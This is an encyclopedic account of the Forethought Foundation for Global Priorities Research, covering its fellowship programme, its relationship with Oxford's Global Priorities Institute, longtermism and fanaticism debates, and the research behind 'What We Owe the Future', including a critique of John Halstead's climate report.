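# The Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research, 2018 to 2024

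## What the Foundation was for, and how it differed from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute

The Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research (the Foundation, for short) was a small organisation in Oxford that promoted and paid for academic work on how to do the most good, with particular attention to the very long run. It operated from 2018 to 2024 under the direction of the philosopher William MacAskill. It gave stipends to graduate students in economics and philosophy, and it housed the research for MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022). By 2024 it had wound down its programmes, and a new group that studies artificial intelligence, called simply Forethought, grew out of its legal and administrative shell. MacAskill co-founded the new group too, and the EA Forum's *Forethought Foundation* entry warns readers not to confuse the two. (The EA Forum is a discussion site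 for effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out by evidence and argument how to help others as much as they can.)

### Global priorities research and longtermism

Global priorities research is academic work, mostly in philosophy and economics, on how to use limited resources to improve the world as much as possible. When it announced a set of research prizes, the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), an Oxford research centre that set out to found the field, explained that nobody can solve every problem. Anyone who wants to do good therefore has to choose among problems, and then among ways of tackling them, and some choices achieve vastly more for the same money than others. Identifying those choices raises hard questions about how to compare outcomes, predict the effects of an action and act under uncertainty.

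Longtermism is the view that people today should treat making the distant future go better as one of their most important moral tasks. The argument for it starts from how many people are still to be born. If humanity lasts only as long as a typical species, it has hundreds of thousands of years ahead of it. In a paper that the Global Priorities Institute circulated, Tyler John and MacAskill estimated that future people will in all probability outnumber the living by thousands or millions to one.

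The Foundation took a special interest in a strong version of this view. MacAskill describes it in *Nonprofits*, a page of his personal website, as the idea that influence on the very long-run future is "the primary determinant of the value of our actions today". *The case for strong longtermism*, a working paper by MacAskill and Hilary Greaves, GPI's founding director, gives a more exact version, which GPI summarised in its annual report for 2018–19. Strong longtermism is the thesis that, in a wide class of situations, the best option overall, judged in advance, is one of the few available options with the best effects on the very long-run future. If so, people can often ignore short-run effects when comparing their options. Someone can give the far future considerable weight and still reject this thesis.

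Much of the argument depends on the risk of existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or another event that permanently destroys most of humanity's long-term potential, such as an inescapable dystopia. Because such a catastrophe would destroy so much future value, even a very small reduction in its probability can look worth more than a large and certain benefit to people alive now.

The Foundation included the soundness of that reasoning among its research questions. In its *Global Priorities Fellowship* advertisement of November 2018, it invited students to ask whether maximising expected value is right "even when it comes to tiny probabilities of enormous amounts of value". The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. As an invented example, suppose a donor can either save 1,000 lives for certain or buy a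 one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction and so making room for a million billion (10¹⁵) future lives. The expected value of the gamble is 10¹⁵ × 10⁻⁹, or a million lives, which is a thousand times that of the certain option, although the donor's money will almost certainly achieve nothing. The same difficulty arises at any probability *p* above zero, however small, because the gamble has the higher expected value whenever the prize is bigger than *v*/*p*, where *v* is the certain benefit.

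Philosophers call this pattern fanaticism. Some treat it as a reason to give up expected value at the extremes, but many arguments for reducing extinction risk rely on expected value, so giving it up may weaken them too. Ordinary caution does not settle the matter either. In 2018 the Global Priorities Institute reported work by the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, who found that aversion to risk may favour longtermism, depending on whether the altruist cares about the difference their own action makes or about the total value in the world. Aversion to ambiguity, where the probabilities are unclear, gives some reason against longtermism.

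The Forethought Foundation also asked which theories of population ethics support concern for the far future, and how the welfare lost in an extinction compares with the loss of art and science. It asked, too, whether any sufficiently good civilisation would eventually converge on the correct moral view. The answer directly affects what longtermists should fund. If so, survival is most of what matters. If not, broad improvements to society might be worth more in the long run than work against extinction.

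### The launch in 2018

The Foundation posted its fellowship advertisement on 19 November 2018, and MacAskill formally announced the organisation on the EA Forum on 4 December. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that MacAskill had co-founded to support the effective altruism movement, incubated the project. The founders planned to turn it into an independent UK charity in 2019, but it was still a CEA project in June 2022, according to the *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2022) of Effective Ventures, as CEA had been renamed by the time of the report.

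The founding team consisted of MacAskill as director, Laura Pomarius as assistant director, Aron Vallinder as research fellow in philosophy and Philip Trammell as research fellow in economics. They were looking for start-up money and promising graduate students, and hoped to extend their support from philosophy and economics to the humanities and social sciences more generally.

The Foundation said it wanted to support three kinds of research. The first defended or criticised the idea that people should care primarily about the very long-term impact of their actions. The second took that idea as given and worked out what it implied for decisions today. The third was any research that mattered for the very long-term future, even if its author never discussed longtermism.

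The Foundation followed through on its offer to support criticism. Hayden Wilkinson, one of the first fellows, gave a talk whose abstract, in the programme of the Global Priorities Institute's *2nd Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research* (2019), contains a deep challenge to longtermism. The physical world is chaotic, so small acts change everything that comes after them, and nobody can be confident which of two acts will turn out better. In a finite world this is tolerable, because one outcome is still better and an agent can fall back on expected values. But if the future contains infinitely many people, ordinary addition no longer works, and philosophers need special methods to compare outcomes. Wilkinson applied the existing methods to chaotic cases and found that they all failed. None of them ranked either outcome above the other, and none could compare gambles over such outcomes.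 That would leave longtermism without a justification, along with every other practical judgement that one act does more good than another. Wilkinson's solution required giving up some moral principles to which most people in the field are strongly attached.

Trammell's work, which fell under the second heading, concerned philanthropic trusts that would grow for hundreds of years or longer before paying anything out. This proposal makes sense only to someone who already gives heavy weight to people in the distant future.

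### The division of labour with GPI

The founders intended the Foundation to "complement" the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), which had become an official institute of Oxford University in January 2018. GPI was much larger. It had raised £5.5 million by late 2019, and by early 2022 it employed 15 full-time researchers, who wrote papers, ran workshops and supervised visitors. GPI's programmes mostly required people to come to Oxford, whereas the Foundation was to support academics wherever they worked.

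Student funding shows the intended split most clearly. The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) offered scholarships to graduates who came to Oxford for a doctorate, and prizes to those already there. A prize was worth £5,000 a year, according to GPI's page *The winner of the Derek Parfit Memorial Prize has been announced*. The Foundation's fellowship paid the same sum to students at any university. A comment under GPI's 2018 update referred doctoral students outside Oxford to the Foundation.

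The founders also promised to improve the experience of GPI's visitors, save its staff time and advise it on strategy. This help was probably useful, since GPI was then advertising for a head of research operations whose duties ran from seminars and visitor programmes to fundraising, communications and the accounts. Three years later GPI was still short of staff, and it reported that it had shelved a project to measure its own progress because its research manager had resigned. The operations staff of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) served both organisations, though *CEA's 2019 Annual Review* puts GPI among those that received less of this support than the Foundation did.

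### Where the two bodies overlapped

MacAskill worked at both organisations throughout the Foundation's existence, as the Foundation's director and as co-founder and senior research fellow of GPI. While a graduate student in economics at Oxford, Trammell worked with GPI, belonged to the Foundation's founding staff and held one of its fellowships. Vallinder, MacAskill and GPI's Teruji Thomas wrote a technical report that GPI published in 2022. Wilkinson went from a Foundation fellowship to a research post at GPI in August 2021.

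The geographical division between Forethought and GPI was never strict. Forethought's *Global Priorities Fellows* page, which its successor still hosts, lists fourteen fellows from 2019 who stayed on for 2020, and three of them, including Trammell, were Oxford students. Ten of the fourteen spoke at the July 2019 workshop, which GPI and Forethought organised together. GPI said in its 2018–19 report that a key part of its mission was to increase the production of global priorities research in academia at large, and its three online workshops in 2020–21 drew 61 economists and 118 philosophers from elsewhere.

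Like the Institute, the Foundation did not only fund research by others. It had research fellows from the start, and in March 2021 it was considering hiring more, who might write for other scholars or for a broader audience.

Over time the Foundation and GPI moved closer together. They shared a building, Trajan House, with CEA. They ran a joint application process for the fellowship and GPI's summer visits, and for 2023 they merged the two schemes. They also awarded joint prizes for research in 2022, open to anyone. Jeffrey Sanford Russell's *On two arguments for fanaticism* won best overall paper. It addressed the problem of tiny probabilities, which the Foundation had put to its first applicants. Karri Heikkinen won the philosophy prize for graduate students with a paper on a challenge to strong longtermism. Effective Ventures also held a fund for GPI alongside the Foundation's.

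### What a separate charity could do

Two differences remained. First, the Foundation still paid the fellows' £5,000 stipend after the merger, as GPI told applicants, although GPI hosted and supervised them in Oxford. It is unclear whether university rules prevented GPI from paying students enrolled elsewhere or whether paying them through a charity was simply easier.

The more important difference was that the Foundation advocated effective altruism and longtermism, while the Global Priorities Institute as an institution took no side. The institute's *Philosophy Research Agenda* (2024) says that its philosophers did not think of themselves as "collectively advocating a particular view" and that they disagreed about basic premises. Individual members did argue for longtermism, Greaves and MacAskill most prominently, and the institute had made it the main focus of its early research. By 2022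 Effective Ventures was describing the Foundation as furthering effective altruism and longtermism "as ideas" and presenting them in social and traditional media as well as within academia. The Foundation's objectives for that year included marketing *What We Owe the Future* to a broad audience.

This was a change of emphasis from 2018, when the founders spoke mainly of academic research and invited critics to apply. The two aims can coexist, and Wilkinson's fellowship and Heikkinen's prize are evidence that they did to some extent. But a student who doubted longtermism was applying for money to an organisation whose director was publicly promoting it, and would have found GPI's neutrality more reassuring.

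### The closure of GPI

GPI outlasted the Foundation only briefly, closing at the end of July 2025. On its closing page, it said that a community of interested researchers would carry on many threads of its work, but it gave no reason for the closure. Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report* for the year to June 2025 likewise records only that GPI had ceased operations.

GPI does not seem to have planned its closure far in advance. It issued the new philosophy agenda, marked "Version 1", eight months before it closed, and had advertised another round of the joint fellowship for the summer of 2025.

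## The fellowship and the doctoral scholarships

The Global Priorities Fellowship was the Foundation's main programme for students. It combined a small yearly stipend with events, coaching and, at first, a chance of full funding for a doctorate.

### The first call

The first call closed on 27 December 2018. Full-time master's and doctoral students from any country and at any stage could apply, including people still waiting for a place on a programme starting in autumn 2019. The Foundation did not ask for experience in global priorities research, and it encouraged newcomers to the field.

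Fellows received £5,000 a year, and later about $6,500. The first payments were due in September 2019. Fellows applied for one year and could then extend until they finished their degree, through what the Forethought Foundation called a simple process. The Foundation suggested spending the money on research expenses such as conference fees or computer equipment. It also offered sessions with a productivity coach and planned to run and pay for a yearly workshop in Oxford, where fellows could get advice from senior researchers.

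Full doctoral funding was a separate award. Only accepted fellows could apply for it, and the Foundation told them they would have a good chance. Winners who were starting their doctorate in 2019 would be funded from the start.

The two awards differed greatly in value. The page *The Parfit Scholarship*, from the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), gives an idea of what full funding cost at the time. GPI paid Oxford philosophy students' fees and a living allowance of at least £19,000 a year for three years, a total of at least £57,000 before fees. The Foundation's stipend was about a quarter of the yearly allowance.

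The number of doctoral scholarships the Foundation awarded is unknown, and there seems to be no public list of holders or amounts. No confirmed holder is named, but the best candidate is Zach Freitas-Groff, a 2019 fellow who now investigates AI grants at Longview, an adviser to philanthropists. According to Longview's *Dr Zach Freitas-Groff* page, the Foundation supported his economics doctorate at Stanford, as did the US National Science Foundation and a Stanford research institute. The Foundation's support could have been a scholarship or just the stipend. By 2022 the published benefits of the fellowship no longer included doctoral funding, so the Foundation had probably dropped it, or at least stopped advertising it.

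### From a stipend to a summer in Oxford

By 2022 the stipend lasted one year and fellows could renew it only once. Early-career postdocs could now join, but without a stipend.

The Foundation had also tied the fellowship to GPI's Early Career Conference Programme, which brought doctoral students, postdocs and junior faculty to Oxford for four weeks in June, with travel and accommodation paid. Each visitor worked on one project under a GPI supervisor and presented it at a closing conference. The two programmes shared an application. According to GPI, applicants for the visit sent a one-page research proposal, while those who wanted only the fellowship sent a writing sample. Everyone accepted for the visit automatically became a fellow unless they opted out.

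Owen Clifton, a doctoral student in Canada, did both in 2022. His project, according to Queen's University's *Owen Clifton wins Global Priorities Fellowship*, asked whether non-consequentialists should be longtermists. (Non-consequentialists think that more than its consequences can make an act right or wrong.)

In 2023 the two schemes merged into the Oxford Global Priorities Fellowship. According to the Global Priorities Institute's announcement, *Oxford Global Priorities Fellowship*, all fellows would spend 12 June to 7 July in Oxford, each developing a new project with a supervisor, and would present their plans to one another at the end. Those who completed the research could return the following June to present it and compete for a prize.

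Fellows probably gained more from this than from the old scheme, since they now had a supervisor and a deadline. But students who could not spend a month in Oxford could no longer take part, even though the Foundation had set out to support academics wherever they worked.

There was no programme in 2024. The Global Priorities Institute planned the next one for 15 June to 10 July 2025, but marked the Foundation's stipend "to be confirmed". Its notice gave two dates when applications would open, one of them several months after the programme was due to end. It is unclear whether the 2025 round took place. The Institute closed three weeks after the programme's planned end date.

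### Who the fellows were

The lists of fellows that survive on the successor's website cover only part of the programme. Fırat Akova is on neither the 2019 list nor the 2022 list, but he describes himself as a Global Priorities Fellow on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers.

The first call had advertised five places. Forethought's earlier list names 14 people and includes only those who stayed for a second year, so the Foundation took at least 14, almost three times as many as it had planned. Ten of the 14 worked in economics or a related field, such as sustainable development, and four in philosophy. At least three of the economists studied poverty or public services in developing countries. None of the 14 mentioned artificial intelligence in their short biographies.

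The 2022 cohort was much larger. Forethought lists 37 people, roughly 18 of them economists and 15 philosophers, counting philosophers of science and medicine. The other four worked on law, politics, psychology and long-term policy analysis. Some of the cohort had chosen subjects at the centre of the field, such as population ethics or the psychology of existential risk, while many worked on other topics, including placebo treatments, earthquake risk, clinical trials, discrimination and the market for talent. That is consistent with the first call, which had asked for newcomers, but it also means the Foundation was paying for a good deal of research with no obvious bearing on the far future.

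Six of the 37 mentioned AI, machine learning or automation. Fergus McCormack listed AI among several interests, Eric Donald studied how the tax code should respond to automation, and Caleb Maresca applied machine learning to investment portfolios. Jen Semler and Paul de Font-Reaulx were interested in moral agency and moral thinking in machines. Only Nicholas Emery-Xu, an economist at UCLA, worked on both machine learning and the risks of competition over technology.

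The cohort was cheap for its size. Ross Pain was already a postdoc, so at most 36 people received a stipend. At £5,000 each, the stipends would have cost £180,000, not counting coaching, events or renewals for earlier fellows. The same money would have funded about three doctoral scholarships on GPI's terms, excluding fees.

### What some of them did next

Hayden Wilkinson published *In defence of fanaticism* in the journal *Ethics* in 2022. According to a reader's *Summary* on the EA Forum, the paper opens with a donor who can spend $2,000 either to prevent one death from malaria with certainty or to fund research into "positronium" that has a minute chance of creating astronomically many blissful lives.

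Wilkinson argues that choosing malaria, as most people would, is harder to defend than it looks. Suppose that a slightly smaller chance of a vastly greater good is always better. The donor can then start with the life saved for certain and make one such trade after another until only the minute chance is left. To avoid ending there, the donor must refuse one of the trades, or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Greaves and MacAskill cite the paper in response to the objection that strong longtermism is fanatical.

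Wilkinson lists the 2019 fellowship on his CV, along with a 2020 talk on this paper at the Foundation's seminar. After his time at GPI, he became a lecturer at the University of Western Australia. Kosonen, another 2019 fellow, worked on the same problem. She writes in *Petra Kosonen*, a short profile, that the central theme of her Oxford thesis was how to treat tiny probabilities of vast value. She does not mention the Foundation there.

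Daniel Bressler, also a 2019 fellow, studied a much nearer-term problem. *The mortality cost of carbon* (Bressler, 2021) added deaths from changing temperatures to DICE, a model that economists use to weigh the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming. In the model's baseline, with 4.1 °C of warming by 2100, every additional 4,434 tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 cause one extra death by the end of the century. That is the amount 3.5 average Americans emit in their lifetimes.

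Counting these deaths raises the social cost of carbon, the estimated damage from emitting one more tonne, from $37 to $258. The best policy in the model changes from gradual cuts beginning in 2050 to full decarbonisation by 2050. The uncertainty is wide, and in the low estimate the extra emissions save lives on balance. The count stops at 2100, so accepting the result does not require longtermism. Bressler lists only Columbia University affiliations in the paper, and it is unclear whether the Foundation helped fund it.

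Basil Halperin was a doctoral student in monetary economics at MIT when he joined the 2022 cohort, and he did not mention AI in his biography. Soon afterwards he wrote a paper with Trevor Chow and J. Zachary Mazlish on how financial markets would react if investors expected AI to transform the economy. They argue that real interest rates (rates after inflation) would rise whether people expected AI to make them much richer or to kill them, because in both cases they would have less reason to save. With less saving, borrowers would have to pay more. Low long-term real rates would then suggest that markets do not expect such AI soon.

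The paper tests part of this with data on inflation-linked bonds and surveys of expected inflation, and finds that higher growth expectations raise long-term real rates. The claim about extinction rests on theory. Halperin (2023) describes the paper in his CV, where he also lists first prize in a contest on AI run by Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. He lists the Global Priorities Fellowship too, but attributes it to GPI instead of the Foundation, an understandable mistake given the joint application. He is now an assistant professor at the University of Virginia, whose *Basil Halperin* page lists the economics of AI as one of his two fields.

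Freitas-Groff's research bears most directly on longtermism. Anyone who hopes to influence the distant future through politics needs to know how long political decisions last. He collected the histories of more than 800 US state policies that voters had narrowly passed or narrowly rejected since 1900. The outcome of a very close vote is largely luck, so comparing narrow wins with narrow defeats shows what the vote itself changed. He estimated that passing a referendum raised the chance of the policy being in force 20, 40 or even 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points.

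### How much credit the stipend deserves

The Foundation picked these people because they were promising, and most of them would probably have done well without it. Several were already at MIT, Harvard, Stanford or Princeton. Wilkinson had worked for the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2016 and for the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) in 2018, and was giving conference talks on infinite value before the Foundation paid its first stipend. Harry Lloyd, of the 2022 cohort, published a paper in GPI's working paper series in 2021. Halperin's CV lists five other grants and fellowships from his years at MIT.

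Measuring what the fellowship added would require comparing the fellows with applicants the Foundation narrowly rejected, much as Freitas-Groff compared close votes. The Foundation does not seem to have published such a comparison, and with so few fellows the result would have been rough anyway.

The £5,000 was unlikely to affect whether a student who already had a funded place wrote the thesis. The events and contacts more plausibly changed what some fellows wrote about. Halperin's turn to AI fits this explanation, but many other economists were taking up the subject at the time.

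### The complaint that it found nothing new to do

After the Foundation closed, a commenter on the EA Forum wrote that in six years the Foundation had apparently found no practical and promising longtermist intervention that people were not already discussing before 2018. The commenter had only just realised that the Foundation and Forethought were different organisations, and did not review the research the Foundation had supported.

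The Foundation had not set itself this test. Its stated aim was to promote academic work, including work critical of longtermism, and successful criticism would leave donors with fewer things to fund. The Foundation also chose many fellows whose research was never likely to produce an intervention.

The complaint still has some force, because the Foundation did ask researchers to work out what longtermism implied for decisions today. Among the fellows' work, *Longtermist Institutional Reform* (2021), by Tyler John and MacAskill, might count as a practical proposal. They argue in the abstract on PhilArchive that most governments' practices are badly at odds with the interests of future generations. John held a fellowship from the Foundation, according to Longview's *Dr Tyler John* page, but campaigns to represent future people in politics predate it.

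Philip Trammell proposed trusts that would last for centuries, which a donor could set up now. The idea was hardly new, since Benjamin Franklin left money to Boston and Philadelphia on much the same principle.

The commenter is therefore probably right about novelty, at least in the fellows' best-known work. But longtermist donors may have needed other things more than novelty. Freitas-Groff's estimate gives them a reason to expect that a narrow referendum victory will still matter in 40 years, which helps anyone choosing between a political campaign and a project whose effects fade quickly.

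## Research for What We Owe the Future, and John Halstead's climate report

MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* that people in the distant future matter as much as people alive now, that there may be vastly more of them, and that we can affect how their lives go. He recommends preventing catastrophes that would end or permanently damage civilisation, and improving the values that may guide it for a very long time.

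### How the Foundation supported the book

The Foundation housed the researchers for *What We Owe the Future* and commissioned work from outsiders. John Halstead, who helped set up a climate fund at the charity Founders Pledge, began a long study of climate change for the book in 2021. He may have been one of the extra research fellows the Foundation was considering hiring that March. In his report, he thanks Max Daniel and Stephen Clare as colleagues. It is unclear which of the three were employees of the Foundation and which, if any, were contractors.

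The book's team also sought outside advice, which led to a public dispute. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article *What “longtermism” gets wrong about climate change*, Torres (2022) claimed that the team had never consulted five of the researchers whom the book thanks. An unsigned reply under the article, apparently from the team, said that the team had asked 106 experts for feedback, including all five. According to the reply, one of the five had been too busy to help, and the team had thanked that person by mistake.

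Twelve reports appeared alongside What We Owe The Future, and the book's *Supplementary Materials* page briefly describes each. Their subjects range from violence among hunter-gatherers to the number of neurons in vertebrates. One sets out a framework for judging how much a change matters in the long run, based on how much value it adds per unit of time, how long it lasts, and whether it would have happened anyway.

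### Potatoes, future lives and lasting values

*Potatoes* (Villalobos and Sevilla, 2023), a review that the Foundation commissioned, re-examined a 2011 paper in which the economists Nunn and Qian claimed that the potato's arrival from the Americas caused about a quarter of the growth in Old World population between 1700 and 1900. Nunn and Qian compared places with a lot of land suited to potatoes with places that had little, before and after the crop arrived. The main danger with this method is that Europe is unusually well suited to potatoes and was also growing for unrelated reasons at the time, so the comparison could attribute that growth to the potato.

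Villalobos and Sevilla reran the analysis and confirmed the estimate that potatoes accounted for a quarter of population growth between 1700 and 1900. On their figures, the population grew to 2.47 times its 1700 level, and would have grown to 1.95 times without potatoes. (They measure the share in logarithms, which suit compound growth. The natural logarithm of 2.47 is about 0.90 and that of 1.95 is about 0.67, and the gap of 0.23 is about a quarter of 0.90.) When they compared countries only with others on the same continent, the share fell to about a sixth.

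The finding looks sound, but one check on it is in doubt. Neighbouring countries tend to resemble one another, which can make a result look more certain than it is. To rule this out, Villalobos and Sevilla relied partly on the work of another economist, who had since told them that he no longer trusted his method. They also note that they cannot tell from the data whether potatoes permanently increased the rate of population growth or raised populations once to a higher level. The difference is large for longtermists, because only the first effect keeps growing.

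A companion report estimated that if humanity stays on Earth, the expected number of future lives is at least 100 trillion (10¹⁴), about a thousand times the 100 billion people who have lived so far. On bolder assumptions, it is about 10³⁰. Both numbers are expected values, so they can come almost entirely from an unlikely case. Even at a probability of one in 10¹⁶, a future with 10³⁰ lives would add as much to the expected number as the whole Earth-bound estimate. Relying on the larger number therefore raises the problem of tiny probabilities. MacAskill's argument does not need it, since 100 trillion future lives is already a great many.

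*AGI and Lock-In* is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do more or less any intellectual task people can. Until now, no ruler or institution has been able to fix a society's values permanently, because people die and their successors change their minds. According to the report, AGI would make it possible to store a detailed specification of almost any set of values without loss. AGI-run institutions could then competently pursue those values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. This is a claim about technical feasibility, not about whether anyone would do it, and the values could just as well be bad. Of the twelve reports, this one is closest to the AI research that MacAskill later took up.

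### Halstead's climate report

Climate change is an obvious subject for longtermists because its effects last so long. Without deliberate removal, carbon dioxide takes hundreds of thousands of years to fall back to natural levels. Seas will probably rise by 75 cm this century, and will rise by about 10 metres over 10,000 years. *Climate Change & Longtermism* (Halstead 2023), a report of more than 400 pages first posted in 2022, estimates how likely climate change is to cause an existential catastrophe. Halstead concludes that climate change is one of the world's most important problems, but that people who want to do as much good as possible should usually work on engineered viruses, advanced AI or nuclear war instead.

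Nineteen people reviewed the report, including climate scientists from Purdue, Bristol, Exeter and the UK Met Office, and Daniel Bressler, the Foundation fellow who had estimated the deaths caused by each tonne of carbon dioxide. Halstead compared the depth of their checks to that of a journal's peer review, and the outside experts were paid. But most of them reviewed only particular sections, and Halstead alone decided whether to publish. Peter Watson of Bristol said he had checked parts of the physical science and could not vouch for the rest as an expert. The review is therefore much better evidence for the report's physics than for its estimates of war and extinction.

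### Emissions and warming

Many studies had treated RCP8.5, a scenario with very high emissions, as the world's likely course. Halstead thinks that a medium-low scenario, RCP4.5, is now the most likely one under current policy. An earlier forum post, *Good news on climate change*, had reached the same conclusion. One reason is that clean energy has become cheaper much faster than modellers expected. None of nearly 3,000 model projections had solar investment costs falling by more than 6% a year in the 2010s, but they actually fell by 15% a year.

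Halstead also says that people could recover only 1 to 3 trillion tonnes of carbon from fossil fuels, though some researchers had assumed that 5 or even 10 trillion tonnes were left. Burning all the recoverable carbon would take both large advances in coal extraction and a dramatic slowdown in clean technology, a combination he finds hard to imagine.

Under current policy, Halstead expects about 2.7 °C of warming above pre-industrial levels, with around a 5% chance of reaching 4 °C. The chance of 6 °C, which once seemed to be more than 10%, is now well below 1%. If people burned all the recoverable fossil fuel, the most likely warming would be 7 °C, with a 1 in 6 chance of more than 9.5 °C.

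Halstead's figures for high warming are slightly inconsistent. *Summary of John Halstead's Book-Length Report on Existential Risks From Climate Change*, a 2025 post by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, quotes the body of the report as giving a 1 in 20 chance of more than 3.5 °C. The chance of 4 °C should then be somewhat below 5%, so the executive summary's estimate is, if anything, slightly too pessimistic.

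Noah Scales, a commenter on the EA Forum, found a clearer error. Halstead had written that permafrost holds about 1 trillion tonnes of carbon. Scales pointed out that this covers only the top three metres of soil, and that the usual total is about 1.5 trillion. The correction seems right but makes little difference to the conclusion. Halstead's high-end estimate of the extra warming from thawing permafrost is about 0.1 °C, and 50% more carbon would raise it to 0.15 °C if the release grew in proportion. A fast release as methane, which traps much more heat at first, would cause more warming.

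The premises about emissions and warming are the best supported in the report. They rest on a large published literature, and specialists checked them, but they assume that governments will at least keep their current policies.

### Could warming itself cause extinction?

Halstead thinks the most plausible route to extinction is a runaway greenhouse, in which warming feeds on itself until the planet is uninhabitable. Models suggest this would need at least 3,000 parts per million of carbon dioxide, compared with about 415 when he was writing, and there is not enough recoverable fossil fuel to reach that level. The Earth has also been more than 17 °C hotter several times without a runaway. Warming accompanied mass extinctions before the Cretaceous period, which began 145 million years ago, but has not since. Halstead discusses the theory that ecology and geography made life more vulnerable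 in the earlier period, when the continents formed a single landmass. The comparison with today is imperfect because most past warming was slower.

In one calculation, Halstead puts the chance that people will ever burn all the fossil fuels at 1 in 500,000, and the chance of more than 9.6 °C of warming if they do at 1 in 6. Multiplying the two gives 1 in 3 million. He built several models of this risk and struggled to get any of them above 1 in 100,000.

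The short calculation is pessimistic in treating all warming above 9.6 °C as fatal to humanity, but it assumes no risk of extinction at lower temperatures. The result also depends almost entirely on the 1 in 500,000 chance of burning everything. If that chance were 1 in 1,000, the result would be 1 in 6,000. Readers can no longer check how Halstead arrived at his figures, because the spreadsheets have been deleted. In 2025 a commenter asked Forethought, the Foundation's successor, for a backup of the risk model and reported that Forethought apparently had none.

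The same commenter doubted that anyone could justify such low numbers. He accepted that the risk was below 1%, because otherwise climate models would show a noticeable chance of extinction. But he was not confident that the risk was below 0.1%, because the models' assumptions may fail in extreme conditions. Another commenter put the total risk at between 0.01% and 0.1%, at least ten times Halstead's upper limit, with most of it coming from a sudden release of methane frozen under the sea.

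The doubt is reasonable. If, for illustration, there were a 1% chance that scientists are badly wrong about extreme warming, and a 1% chance of extinction if they are, the risk would be at least 1 in 10,000, whatever the standard models imply. Halstead has good grounds for saying that direct extinction is very unlikely, but much weaker grounds for putting the risk at 1 in 100,000. The first commenter still thought that the risk from AI was far higher, so accepting his objection would not change the ranking.

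The claims about farming in extreme heat are another weak point. MacAskill wrote in the book that even 15 °C of warming would not pass lethal limits for crops in most regions. A reader commenting under Torres's article objected that crops can survive and still lose nearly the whole harvest if temperatures reach about 30 to 34 °C at flowering. Keith Wiebe, a food policy researcher and one of Halstead's reviewers, also disagreed with some of Halstead's claims about farming under extreme warming. If these critics are right, the worst case is more severe than Halstead and MacAskill suggest, but no more likely.

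### War and cascading risks

Climate change could also contribute to a catastrophe that has another direct cause. Halstead concentrates on war between great powers. He thinks the most plausible route is that warming damages farming, failed harvests lead to civil conflict, and the conflict draws in other states. He finds it hard to see this driving a war between the United States and China or Russia. He considers it more plausible for India and Pakistan, or India and China, but even there he expects other causes to matter much more. His best guess is that the indirect risk of existential catastrophe from climate change is about 1 in 100,000, and he struggles to get his estimate above 1 in 1,000.

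This is the weakest part of the report. The best guess and the upper figure differ by a factor of a hundred, and Halstead says there is essentially no literature on many of the considerations behind them. He also took the size of the risks from AI, engineered pandemics and other technologies largely as given, and those risks determine how dangerous he thinks a great-power war would be.

Gideon Futerman, who studies solar geoengineering and existential risk, objected that the report never mentions systemic or cascading risks, in which one failure sets off others across a connected system. In one of Futerman's scenarios, countries adapt to warming by concentrating food production in a few places and protecting it with fragile technology, so a single shock can do much more damage. In another, a deadly pandemic forces countries to cut trade while climate change is reducing harvests, and together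 they cause a collapse that neither would have caused alone.

Halstead replied that every risk is either direct or indirect, so anyone who has assessed both accurately has assessed the total risk. A.C. Skraeling, a pseudonymous commenter, answered that covering every risk doesn't make a method good, since one could also sort risks by whether their names have an odd or even number of letters. Halstead accepted the comparison and said that if the estimates for both of those groups were right, the total would be right too.

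He is correct about the logic, but this does little to answer the objection. Futerman complained that the estimate for indirect risk is too low because Halstead did not look for certain interactions, and relabelling the categories cannot show that he did. But Halstead had discussed food, drought, migration and conflict at length, and he asked his critics for a concrete chain of events that he had missed. Futerman gave one but put no probability on it, so the critics have shown that the estimate may leave something out, but not how much.

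They also complained that Halstead did not cite the main academic papers on climate change as a global catastrophic risk. He said that he had read them and answered their claims throughout the report, and that one had come out only two weeks before he published. Citing the papers would have made his answers easier to check. The cascade view has since developed further. For example, Beard and Kemp (2024) consider what the study of existential risk can learn from climate research. Their chapter in *Existential Change* follows an empirical study of one such cascade.

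Halstead relies on economic models in which 4 °C of warming does damage equivalent to about 5% of world GDP, while incomes grow by several hundred per cent by 2100. Karthik Tadepalli, another commenter, raised the more awkward problem for a longtermist that some of these models stop at 2100, which amounts to giving all later damage no weight. Halstead replied that if this is the most important century in history, then the effects of climate change within it largely determine its long-run effects. Tadepalli answered that if the century matters because of AI and engineered pandemics, and climate change barely affects either, then climate damage before 2100 is no more important than damage afterwards. Halstead's position depends on a view about this century that many readers will not share, and those readers would have to add the later damage.

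### Where extra effort should go

Halstead's final step is to ask what someone should do with their time and money, given how others are already spending theirs. A problem can deserve a large share of society's money and still be a poor choice for the next donor if others have already funded the best projects. Halstead wants governments and companies to spend more on climate change and other catastrophic risks to receive comparable attention. This partly answers Torres, who wrote that longtermist writing leaves readers with "a rosy picture of the climate crisis". Halstead also expects warming to do the most harm to poor countries, some of which may be left worse off than they are today.

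He says the conclusion depends on the other risks being neglected. Society spends about $1 trillion a year on climate change, including about $10 billion from philanthropists. He asks readers to imagine that philanthropists spent only a few million dollars a year on climate change and society as a whole spent a million, and says the other risks are in an even worse position.

A commenter objected that this was an exaggeration. Governments devote much money and attention to nuclear weapons, and they have spent billions on biodefence, even if not always wisely. Philanthropic spending on catastrophic risks had reached hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Halstead agreed and said he would amend the passage, but the version on the book's website still contains it. If philanthropists gave $300 million a year to the other risks, climate change would receive about 30 times as much, whereas the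 original comparison implied a ratio in the thousands.

The *Climate change* page from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours gives most readers the same advice as Halstead, because other risks seem larger and more neglected. MacAskill co-founded 80,000 Hours, so this support is not very independent. But the point about size is important, because Halstead's own figures would largely support his conclusion even without considering neglect.

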